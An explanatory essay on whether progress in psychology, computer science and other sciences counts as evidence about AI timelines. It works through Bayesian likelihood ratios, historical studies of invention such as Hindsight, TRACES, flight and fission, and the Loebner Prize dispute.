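# Progress in computer science, psychology and cognitive science as evidence about AI timelines

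## How progress in one science can count as evidence about another

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. It is usually a probability distribution over dates, though many people name a single year. The ability may be doing most human jobs or, in the oldest well-known case, holding a typed conversation as a person would. A near-term forecast predicts that AI will reach the stated ability within about ten years.

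People who forecast AI progress, and their critics, have often argued from the state of neighbouring sciences: computer science, psychology, cognitive science (the study of the mind as an information processor) and sometimes neuroscience. The argument is that if a machine that could converse were ten years away, researchers who study language, memory and reasoning should already be making the discoveries it will need. Many of these arguments can now be checked against what happened. In 2002, Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet publicly on whether a machine would pass a Turing test. Language models, the neural networks behind today's conversational AI, are trained to predict text and now pass such tests.

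Forecasters look to other sciences because direct evidence is thin. The event they are predicting happens only once, so they can't learn from earlier misses as weather forecasters do. There is also no agreed way to measure how much progress is still needed. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the field in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He found that forecasters rarely defined the ability they were predicting, so two people who gave different dates may have been predicting different things. Almost none of them explained their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to identify the faulty number. Muehlhauser's own 70 per cent interval for machines that could do nearly all human jobs ran from 10 to 120 years.

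The record of published dates is not encouraging either. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) drew on a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. It reduced each of the 95 to a single year and found that they often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast was about twenty years away, with 34 of the 95 falling between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) returned to the data, left out every date beyond 2100, and still found a standard deviation of 26 years and no sign that predictions were converging.

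According to psychologists who study expertise, whose work Armstrong and Sotala summarise, experts do well on repetitive tasks that give quick feedback and that they can break into parts. They do badly on unique tasks where feedback comes late or never. Predicting when AI will arrive is such a task, so these psychologists would expect experts to do it badly.

Armstrong and Sotala were wrong to report in the 2012 paper that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, a widely repeated claim that also appears in the 2014 paper. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to separate experts from non-experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, for instance by a model or by appeal to expert authority, and several people, including Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong then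 sorted the data again. Of the predictions by researchers working specifically on general AI, 54 per cent fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, though the samples were very small. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but still held that experts predict AI poorly, because that conclusion also rests on their wide disagreement, the many failed predictions and the research into expertise.

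An expert's predicted date for AI is weak evidence without supporting reasoning. Armstrong and Sotala advised breaking the problem into parts and tying the forecast to something observable. An argument from the state of psychology or computer science is at least an attempt to do that.

### Turing's test and Turing's forecast

Human-level conversation means open-ended text conversation that competent judges cannot tell from a person's. The usual check is the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and must say which is the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the judge knows that one of the two is a machine, and the machine has to withstand questioning over a good number of trials. Fooling someone who is off guard therefore does not count. The test's difficulty depends heavily on the length of the conversation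 and the skill of the judge, so a claim that a machine has passed means little unless it specifies both.

The mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed the test, predicted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so judges could still identify the machine fairly often even if it met Turing's figure. Because it also assumed an average judge and only five minutes of questions, his forecast for about 2000 described something well short of human-level conversation.

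Turing gave a much later date for a harder test. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He made the two forecasts less than two years apart, but their dates differ by half a century or more. The forecast for the easier test failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the programs that entered the best-known annual contest at the end of the century came nowhere near the level he had predicted.

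Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, but he offered an early example of reasoning from the state of computer science. He guessed that the imitation game would need about a billion binary digits of storage, noted that ten million was already practicable in 1950, and judged the machines of the day fast enough. The remaining task was programming. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he reckoned that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish it. The method is to list what the machine needs, identify what is already available, and estimate how long the rest will take.

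Turing then suggested a quicker way, which was to write a program for a simple "child machine" and educate it. To write the adult program, somebody has to know how adults do what they do; Turing described programming as asking a person how he performs an operation and translating the answer into instructions. The teacher of a child machine needs to know far less, and will often, he wrote, be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". A forecaster in 1950 would therefore have learned a good deal from progress in psychology about the prospects of the hand-written program, but rather little about those of the machine that learns.

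### The inference and its arithmetic

A precursor is an advance in a neighbouring science that forecasters expect to come before the AI ability they are forecasting. Forecasters can use precursors to argue that an ability is near or that it is far off. Sceptics usually argue that it is far off because the needed advances are missing. Muehlhauser gives an example in which someone reasons that human-level AI requires hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a combination of logical and statistical methods, that nobody is close to any of these, and that human-level AI must therefore be at least twenty years away. He had not seen anyone support such a minimum with much more than gut feeling, though he relied on one himself when he predicted that human-level AI would not arrive within ten years.

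Optimists argue that because advances are arriving, advanced AI is nearer than people thought. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) turns this reasoning into a procedure. Experts, including cognitive scientists, developmental psychologists and computer scientists, would name the milestones on the way to some AI ability. They would then draw an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first allows progress on the second. Milestones with many outgoing arrows are the "canaries" to watch for early warning.

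Nobody can consistently accept the argument in one direction and reject it in the other, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 per cent makes odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In the form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), the rule is:

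**odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | near) / P(evidence | not near)**

Here "near" means arrival within ten years, and P(evidence | near) is the probability of the evidence if arrival is near. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The evidence raises the forecast if this ratio is above 1, lowers it if the ratio is below 1, and leaves it unchanged if the ratio is exactly 1, even if the evidence is scientifically interesting.

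Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent probability to AI reaching human-level conversation within ten years. She thinks the probability of visible progress in some precursor is 0.8 if AI will reach that level in time and 0.5 if it won't. If she finds no progress, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so her odds fall from 0.25 to 0.1 and her forecast falls to about 9 per cent. If she finds progress, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so her odds rise to 0.4 and her forecast rises to about 29 per cent.

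Her two possible estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, must average to her original 20 per cent. Before looking, she expects to find progress with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56, and weighting 29 per cent by 0.56 and 9 per cent by 0.44 gives about 20 per cent. A critic who treats a decade without progress in psychology as evidence against AI forecasts must therefore accept that a decade of progress would have supported them. The two effects need not be the same size. When everyone expects progress, finding it changes their estimates little, while failing to find it changes them a lot.

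Forecasters who start with different probabilities can agree on the likelihood ratio, which sets how much the evidence should shift their odds, and still disagree about the final probability. For example, the same disappointing search would lower an enthusiast's estimate from 60 per cent to about 38 and a sceptic's from 5 per cent to about 2.

It is harder to say where the 0.8 and the 0.5 come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with different starting points can agree on such numbers when they know the objective chance, when they know how often events of that sort occur if the hypothesis is true, or when the hypothesis logically entails the evidence. If the machine's arrival within ten years entailed that the precursor already existed, the precursor's absence would reduce the forecast to zero, but AI forecasters can seldom claim such a strong connection. Frequencies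 from earlier inventions are a more realistic source, though an imperfect one, because people can dispute which inventions resemble AI.

The 0.5 deserves as much scrutiny as the 0.8 but tends to get less. It is the background rate, the probability that the science would show this progress even if the machine were a long way off. Psychologists publish striking results in most decades, so the rate may be higher than 0.5. If it were 0.75, finding progress would raise the forecast only from 20 per cent to 21, and finding none would lower it only to 17.

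Some philosophers of science hold that failing to find something counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis made the find very likely. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the deep past regularly argue from absence even when they had no great expectation of finding anything. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, absence counts against a hypothesis whenever the find is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. But the effect is tiny when both probabilities are low. If they are 0.08 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.5, absence moves the forecast from 20 per cent to 19.5. Brewer proposes that arguments from absence are useful because they prompt researchers to investigate the auxiliary assumptions around a hypothesis. For AI forecasts, the assumption that most needs investigating is that the machine requires the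 missing science at all.

### More than one route

Different ways of building the AI in question, or routes, need different precursors. Brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain copied from a scan, needs great advances in neuroscience. A program written by hand to reason as people do needs a good theory of how people reason. A network that learns from text needs a lot of text and computing power, but may not need a theory of reasoning.

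Let w be the share of near-term arrivals that would come by a route needing the precursor. Let a be the probability of seeing progress in the precursor if the machine is coming by that route, and b the probability of seeing it if the machine is coming by some other. Then:

**P(progress | near) = w·a + (1 − w)·b**

If w = 0.4, a = 0.95 and b = 0.5, the probability of progress given near arrival is 0.38 + 0.30 = 0.68. With the background rate still at 0.5, the likelihood ratio for finding no progress is 0.32/0.5 = 0.64, and the forecast falls from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent. This is a smaller drop than in the single-route example, where the forecast fell to 9 per cent, even though the precursor is almost indispensable on the one route that needs it.

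When b equals the background rate r, the likelihood ratio is 1 − w(a − r)/(1 − r) for absence and 1 + w(a − r)/r for presence. Both ratios approach 1 as w approaches zero. The table uses a = 0.95, r = 0.5 and a starting probability of 20 per cent throughout.

| Share of near-term arrivals that need the precursor (w) | Forecast if progress is absent | Forecast if progress is present |
|---|---|---|
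| 1 | 2% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 21% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, neither success nor failure in the neighbouring science is a reason to change a predicted date, unless progress in the two fields has a shared cause. For example, cheaper computers might speed up both psychology and AI, which would raise b above the background rate. Progress in psychology would then be some evidence that AI will arrive soon, even with w at zero.

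A forecaster who can imagine only one way of building the machine has set w to 1, usually without noticing. The gap between 2 per cent and 14 per cent in the table comes entirely from allowing for other routes. Muehlhauser gives a reason to expect such routes. He argues that it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it, because there is more economic incentive to achieve a capability than to use any particular technical solution.

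Some routes are also missing from everyone's list. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", where enough work and money will reach the goal, from insight, which requires a new idea. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had studied heavily but not yet proved when they wrote in 2014. If an unforeseen idea can open a new route to conversing machines, no forecaster is justified in setting w to exactly 1.

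### Three questions for every case

The question about w is whether the precursor was needed, and people answer it too quickly because "needed" has a strong and a weak sense. In Cremer and Whittlestone's diagrams, an arrow means at least that progress on one milestone allows progress on another, and experts may choose to reserve arrows for cases where the progress is necessary. A theory of how children acquire grammar might well help someone build a machine that can converse, but an argument from absence requires the much stronger claim that nobody could build one without the theory.

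A forecaster cannot observe a precursor's progress directly, only publications, prizes, test scores and the opinions of colleagues. If observers in the single-route example notice real progress only half the time, the probability of seeing none is 0.6 if arrival is near and 0.75 if it is not. Seeing none then lowers the forecast from 20 per cent to 17, rather than to 9 as before. Seeing progress still raises the forecast as much as it did before, provided that observers do not also report progress where there is none. In a science prone to fashions they may well do so, and then reported progress is weaker evidence too.

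The strength of this evidence depends on the lag, the time between the precursor and the ability that it made possible. If the science typically comes three years before the machine, its absence today is evidence against the machine arriving in the next three years, but not against it arriving later in the decade. If the science typically comes fifteen years before, the precursor of any machine due within ten years should already be at least five years old, so its absence is strong evidence against a machine in that period. A long lag makes the presence of a precursor less informative about the near term. If the lag was fifteen years in one case and fifty in another, a precursor that appeared last year is compatible with a machine in the 2040s or the 2070s, and is of little use for a near-term forecast.

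## Whether earlier inventions were preceded by visible science

Forecasters can look to the history of technology for the lags and probabilities they need. In the 1960s, two US government agencies paid researchers to trace recent inventions back to the research behind them. One study found that undirected science (research with no particular use in view) had contributed almost nothing, while the other found that it had contributed most of the important steps.

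### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense set out to learn what its research spending had produced. Teams of specialists studied 20 recent military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles and a transport aircraft. They looked for science and technology that older systems built for the same job had not used, and traced each one back to "events". *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, defines an event as the occurrence of a novel idea together with the work that examined or tested it. The teams had about three months for each system and looked no further back than the end of the Second World War. They documented 710 events.

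*Project Hindsight* (1967), Sherwin and Isenson's summary of the results in *Science*, reports that only 10 per cent of the innovations in the new systems had existed when engineers designed the older ones. The method made a low figure likely, since the teams were looking for what the older systems lacked. Sherwin and Isenson classed nearly 95 per cent of the 710 events as meeting a recognised defence need and 0.3 per cent, or about two events, as coming from undirected science.

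The final report also estimates that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to go from idea to use in a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. But much of the enabling work did not precede the weapon project. Development of the Lance missile, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 aircraft began only after officials had assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed. The assurances were wrong, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering blamed design engineers who had extrapolated too optimistically from experience. About 41 per cent of Lance's events and 60 per cent of Minuteman II's happened after development had started, so anyone who waited for every precursor before predicting these missiles would have predicted them too late.

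The National Science Foundation, which pays for undirected research, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them). Its researchers traced events as far back as the 1850s. The history of ferrites, for instance, starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the computers of the early 1950s. About 70 per cent of the events were undirected research, which peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation. The rest were development work and "mission-oriented" research, which was aimed at a specific application.

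| Years before the innovation | Undirected research already done | Mission-oriented research already done |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

The TRACES figures give likelihood ratios, though crude ones because they come from only five cases. Suppose a forecaster picks one piece of undirected research that the invention will need and asks whether the invention is ten years away or twenty. If the research is finished, the ratio is 0.85/0.70, or about 1.2 in favour of ten years, which is weak evidence. If it is unfinished, the ratio is 0.15/0.30, or two to one in favour of twenty. Unfinished undirected research is therefore stronger evidence that the invention is far off than finished undirected research is that it is close. Finished mission-oriented research is a better sign that the invention is close, with a ratio of about 1.6.

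The two studies disagreed partly because Hindsight excluded events before 1945. Sherwin and Isenson said that their results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or more. But the cut-off can't be the whole explanation. If it had excluded many earlier events, one would expect the number of events in Hindsight's systems to rise going back towards 1945, whereas it fell.

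The choice of inventions probably mattered more. Hindsight compared improved weapons with their predecessors, so it didn't count science that both generations used, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, even though missiles depend on them. TRACES chose new kinds of inventions, which had no predecessors whose science would be excluded.

The results also depend on what counts as an event. Hindsight gave the transistor no more weight than a minor component, though its final report conceded that people ignorant of wave mechanics would hardly have invented the transistor. In TRACES, each team had considerable discretion in classifying its own events, and work on a new material could count as undirected research there but as technology in Hindsight. Each agency's study also favoured the kind of research that the agency paid for, which may be relevant.

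An AI forecaster who wants to apply a lag from these studies therefore has to decide whether the future AI system is more like an improved missile or the first video recorder. If it is an improved version of a system that already works, most of the remaining advances may be recent, directed and still under way when the project starts. A longer scientific history is more likely if it is a new kind of machine.

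### The distance from patents to papers

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations instead of expert judgement, which let them study millions of inventions. They linked 4.8 million US patents with 32 million research articles and measured the shortest chain of citations between each patent and a paper. A patent that cites a paper is one step away, a patent that cites no paper but cites a patent that does is two steps away, and so on. They measured each paper's distance from the nearest patent the same way.

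They found that 61 per cent of patents led back to a paper, usually in two to four steps. The other 39 per cent had no visible link to science, but the true share with no link is probably smaller because inventors often leave out the science they used. In surveys that Tijssen published in 2002 and Callaert and colleagues in 2014, 30 to 65 per cent of the patents whose inventors reported relying on research cited no scientific paper. The opposite error is also possible, since an inventor may cite a paper that made no difference to the invention.

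Measured in citation links, computer science papers were among the closest to patents and mathematics papers were among the furthest away. This gives some support to treating computer science as the more direct sign of what engineers can soon build, while a theorem usually reaches a patent only through several other papers. The number of links doesn't show how many years a field's research takes to reach a patent.

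Ahmadpoor and Jones also worked forward from the science, which neither Hindsight nor TRACES did. Of the papers that had been cited at all, 80 per cent eventually led to a patent. This is a little discouraging for forecasters, because if most cited papers are connected to some invention, knowing that a line of research will be useful gives them very little help in predicting which invention it will contribute to, or when.

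### Steam, flight and fission

Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine that pumped water from a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of how much work an engine can get from heat in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson put thermodynamics into something like its modern form around 1850. People built steam engines for more than a century before physicists could explain the engines' limits. A critic in 1700 who argued that nobody could build a heat engine without a science of heat would have been wrong.

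Newcomen's engine did have a scientific precursor in the study of air pressure. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure drove the piston into the vacuum. Evangelista Torricelli had demonstrated atmospheric pressure with his barometer in the 1640s, and Denis Papin had built a small model with a piston and condensing steam in 1690. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen, an ironmonger, knew. The lag between the science and the engine is about 70 years if counted from the barometer, 22 years if counted from Papin's model, and negative if counted from thermodynamics, which was developed after the engine.

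Arguments about AI often refer to powered flight. Stuart Shieber used it in 1994 to criticise a prize for machines that hold conversations, and Paul Allen and Mark Greaves used birds in 2011 to argue that a diagram of a brain would not explain how it works. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and studying them contributed something to the aeroplane. Otto Lilienthal's 1889 book on bird flight reported measurements of curved wings, which he later tested in about 2,000 glides. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the Wrights controlled their own gliders by twisting the wings.

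Birds were little help with much of the rest, and the Wrights' aircraft did not flap their wings. When their 1901 glider produced less lift than they had calculated from the published figures, the Wrights built a wind tunnel and tested small model wings. The first powered flight followed on 17 December 1903. They worked without a mathematical theory of lift, which Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were developing between 1902 and 1906. Orville Wright later compared learning from birds to learning a trick from a magician, because once you know how it is done, you see things you had missed.

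In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses this case to argue that the complexity and mystery of the brain are poor evidence that AI is far away. Bird flight was complex, poorly understood and very efficient, so a nineteenth-century sceptic could have concluded that flying machines were far off. Kokotajlo thinks the sceptic would have done better to watch the power-to-weight ratio of engines. He plotted that ratio and found that flight arrived at about the time engines matched the muscles of birds. He argues that the resources available for building AI, above all computing power, are likewise a better guide to when it will arrive. An understanding of birds was a precursor only for machines that copied birds closely, and nobody needed to take that route.

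The case supports him against the argument from mystery, but it counts against the idea that one measurable resource determines when an invention arrives. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a petrol engine of about 52 horsepower, roughly four times as powerful as the Wrights' and not much heavier. His machine fell into the Potomac river twice that autumn, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights were ahead in control and in the design of wings and propellers, which a graph of engine performance would not have shown.

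Nuclear fission fits the optimist's picture far better. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had explained that the nucleus was splitting. In the spring of 1939 teams in Paris and New York found that each fission released more neutrons, which might split further nuclei. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The reactor depended on the discovery of fission and came just under four years after it. In 1937 the absence of any known way to sustain a chain reaction was therefore good evidence against a reactor within two or three years, but poor evidence against one within ten.

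Fission also shows that the disappearance of visible progress can be evidence of an approaching invention. In 1939, published work on fission was evidence that a weapon was approaching. As the work's military importance became clear, physicists in several countries stopped publishing it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals, found that the well-known physicists were no longer publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin, correctly, that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

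### Whether insiders can see it coming

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a much more pessimistic lesson from flight and fission. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he argues that five years before important technologies appear, they very often still seem decades away, even to leading scientists. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible.

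Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same from the inside whether an invention is two years away or fifty. He does not claim that a guess of "fifty years" always means two. If experts are about as likely to say they don't see how to do it when the invention is near as when it is far, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their scepticism is almost no evidence about timing. He grants that there were signs of the coming invention, but says people at the time could not tell which ones mattered. Progress also depends on what the best-informed people know. Three months before he finished the reactor, Fermi no longer thought it impossible, but a physicist outside the project might still have guessed fifty years.

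The title refers to the difference between smoke and a fire alarm. In a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, students filled in questionnaires while smoke entered the room. Students on their own responded 75 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent for students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks smoke is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish. He expects any sign of advanced AI to be open to dispute, as the smoke was. This claim is about social behaviour as well as evidence, so it could be true even if a careful forecaster could read the signs.

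*Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Yudkowsky and to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had used similar examples, questions how much the anecdotes prove. Wright's remark was brief and private, and may not have been a considered forecast. When a colleague pressed Fermi, he said that by "remote possibility" he meant 10 per cent. Events to which a good forecaster gives 10 per cent should happen one time in ten, so a single such event is not much of a failure. Judging Fermi fairly would require a sample of his predictions that had not been selected for being wrong. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". The remark contributed to its own failure as a forecast by helping to provoke Leo Szilard into thinking of the chain reaction.

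Commenters on *Failures in technology forecasting* defended the examples. One said that if dismissing a discovery can prompt someone to make it, technology is even harder to predict than Yudkowsky had claimed. Another said that an expert who calls a 10 per cent chance "remote" misleads listeners just as badly as one who gets the number wrong. Most usefully, Kokotajlo argued that hand-picked cases still count if the set they come from is small. If flight and nuclear weapons are among the 100 most important technologies, at least 2 per cent of those technologies caught nearly everyone by surprise.

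That is a sound minimum, but 2 per cent is far below "very often", and nobody in the exchange had the full list of predictions needed to support the stronger claim. The examples are good evidence that an expert's failure to see a way forward should not push a forecast close to zero, but weak evidence about how often experts fail to see what is coming.

### The advances that led nowhere

The larger studies also chose their examples by outcome. Hindsight and TRACES both started with technologies that worked and traced their origins. So did a later series of studies at the US National Defense University, summarized in *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007). The four subjects of that series, including the Abrams tank and the Apache helicopter, had all reached full-scale production. Such studies can estimate how often an invention had a precursor, but not how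 often a similar advance appeared and no invention followed, which is the background rate in the likelihood ratio.

Suppose researchers in each of 200 fields hope for some invention within twenty years, and 20 of the fields get it. Historians study those 20 and find that 18 had a striking advance beforehand. To judge whether such an advance predicts success, a forecaster also needs to know how many of the other 180 fields had one, and the historians never looked at those.

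| Unsuccessful fields that also had a striking advance | Chance of success after an advance | Chance of success without one |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 180 | 50% | 1% |
| 90 of 180 | 17% | 2% |
| 162 of 180 | 10% | 10% |

The historians would write the same report in all three cases. In the bottom row, an advance is no evidence that success will follow, even though 90 per cent of successes were preceded by one.

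A study that traces the origins of working power stations will miss ZETA, a British fusion machine, because no fusion power station exists. In January 1958 British physicists announced that ZETA had produced neutrons, and John Cockcroft, who headed the research, said he was 90 per cent certain that they came from thermonuclear reactions, the kind a fusion power station would need. To a newspaper reader that January, ZETA would have looked at least as promising as fission had in 1939, but the physicists withdrew the claim within months.

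Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AI. He writes that if we could observe a thousand Earths, we could find out whether a computer's victory at the board game Go reliably comes ten years before human-level AI. We can observe only one Earth, and human-level AI has not yet been built on it.

A historian who traces backward also chooses the precursor after the result is known. For steam the choice is air pressure, for flight the wind tunnel and a light engine, and for fission a chemist's analysis of uranium. Each choice is reasonable, but nearly every invention will have some earlier advance that fits. A forecaster has to name the precursor beforehand and may pick the wrong one, like someone who expected thermodynamics to precede the steam engine or a flapping wing to precede the aeroplane. The 18 out of 20 in the example would then be too high, because it counts the advances that turned out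 to matter rather than the ones people at the time were watching for. This most weakens the argument from absence, which depends on that figure being close to 100 per cent.

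## The Loebner Prize dispute and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 1994 the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued that the Loebner Prize for conversing machines was premature because the science behind them did not yet exist. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and each published his reasons. All three wrote long before language models could converse, so they could not pick precursors to fit the outcome, as historians of steam and flight can.

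### The 1991 contest

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, paid for an annual prize for the most human-like conversation program and reportedly set aside $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Shieber, one of the referees, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

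The prize committee knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, so it made the test easier. Each program and each human competitor had a single topic. The judges had to stick to that topic and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The committee found its ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science.

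Six programs entered, with topics such as dry martinis, burgundy wines and problems in relationships. The committee had planned for four human competitors, but rented computers failed and only two took part. The organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven because the press faced deadlines. Each judge then ranked the eight competitors from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed machines and people.

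On average the judges ranked both people above every program. The best program, by Joseph Weintraub, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic and won $1,500. Five of the ten judges took it for a human. Judges took the other five programs for human in only three of 50 verdicts. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was discussing Shakespeare, for a machine, and at least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

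Weintraub's program mostly repeated the judges' words with the pronouns changed, often wrongly, or gave irrelevant replies. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA had used the same tricks in 1965. Shieber thinks the choice of topic won the prize, because a judge who expects whimsy can excuse nonsense. He asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked the program, and both of Weintraub's suggestions broke the rule against trickery. Computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people. Fooling half the judges was therefore very weak evidence that human-level conversation was near.

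People still drew large and opposing conclusions from the contest. One newspaper called it a breakthrough, while Robert Epstein, the psychologist who directed the contest, said he had learned from it that the field had made little progress in the 25 years since ELIZA. Before the contest, the organisers had told *The Guardian* they were confident that a system would pass within 10 to 20 years.

### Springs and aerofoils

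Shieber thought Epstein had measured the wrong thing. He argued that a prize is useful when it has a clear purpose and the task lies just beyond current technology. His model was the prize that the British industrialist Henry Kremer established in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. Paul MacCready's team won it in 1977 with the Gossamer Condor. By Shieber's account, nobody was actively building such aircraft in 1959, but scientists already understood the aerodynamics, physiology and materials involved. The winners had to solve hard engineering problems but didn't need a new basic discovery.

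A prize can also be offered too early. In 1912 a human-powered hop of one metre, ten centimetres off the ground, was enough to win an award. At about that time the Paris newspaper *La Justice* offered a prize for a human-powered flight from Paris to Versailles and back, and nobody ever won it.

Shieber's comparison for the Loebner Prize is more extreme. He imagines an annual prize for the highest human-powered flight, starting in 1492. A man with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the aerofoil in a year, so the other competitors build bigger springs. After 25 years, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress. Meanwhile, Leonardo da Vinci has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds. Work of that kind will eventually help people build aircraft, but no annual contest in the following four centuries would have detected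 it.

Shieber used the comparison to argue that conversing machines were far off because the science was immature, and that poor contest entries did not show a lack of scientific progress. These claims are compatible, but if contest results are not evidence of how far the science has come, a forecaster needs other evidence that it is immature. Shieber offered little beyond a specialist's judgement. He never named the missing discoveries. He proposed replacing the contest with an occasional award for work in any field that contributed to Turing's goal, but declined to give examples. He also gave no date, saying that the breakthrough would come "at an unpredictable time in the future" and that a direct attempt on a valid test was out of the question for a long time.

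He was right about the next two decades. The organisers' 10-to-20-year window ended in 2011 without a machine that could pass an unrestricted test. In about 2025, language models began to pass five-minute Turing tests judged by students and paid online participants.

Shieber was still using the comparison in 2015, when Science quoted him warning against competitions so far ahead of current AI that they would resemble a prize for space flight in da Vinci's time. In an essay published by the OECD, Anthony Cohn cites a 2016 article in which Shieber judged the full Turing test too hard for a sensible prize. Models passed the five-minute version about nine years later, half the time that Kremer's well-timed prize took to produce a winner. The full test is harder, so this does not prove Shieber wrong about it, but AI was much closer to its goal than Leonardo was to the aeroplane.

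Part of the difficulty was knowing which methods counted as progress. Shieber complained that entrants at the Message Understanding Conferences, language-processing competitions sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, were using less and less sophisticated linguistics and relying instead on spotting keywords and matching templates. He regarded this as like trying to fly by building bigger springs. Today's language models did not come from those techniques, but they also work without an explicit theory of grammar or meaning. A forecaster who treated every move away from linguistic theory as a detour would therefore have dismissed the kind of approach that produced them.

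The Winograd Schema Challenge, a later test, has a similar history. Programs must identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to in sentences where the answer seems to require common sense. The test's designers wanted to prevent success through statistics drawn from large collections of text, but Cohn reports that statistical methods did far better than anyone had anticipated.

### Loebner's reply and the contest's later record

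Loebner (1994), in *Why a Loebner Prize*, answered that he had insisted on an annual award because of the problem with springs. Contestants could take their time over long-term goals, knowing there would be another prize every year. He was not worried that the early winners were primitive, because their weaknesses would encourage other people to enter. He expected the contest to advance AI and to measure the state of the art.

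Loebner also defended trying to fly with springs, arguing that research can be useful even when it fails to reach its original goal. In 1781 Mozart complained that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside. Loebner suggested that if people had seriously tried to fly with springs, they might have understood stress and strain sooner and built more comfortable coaches.

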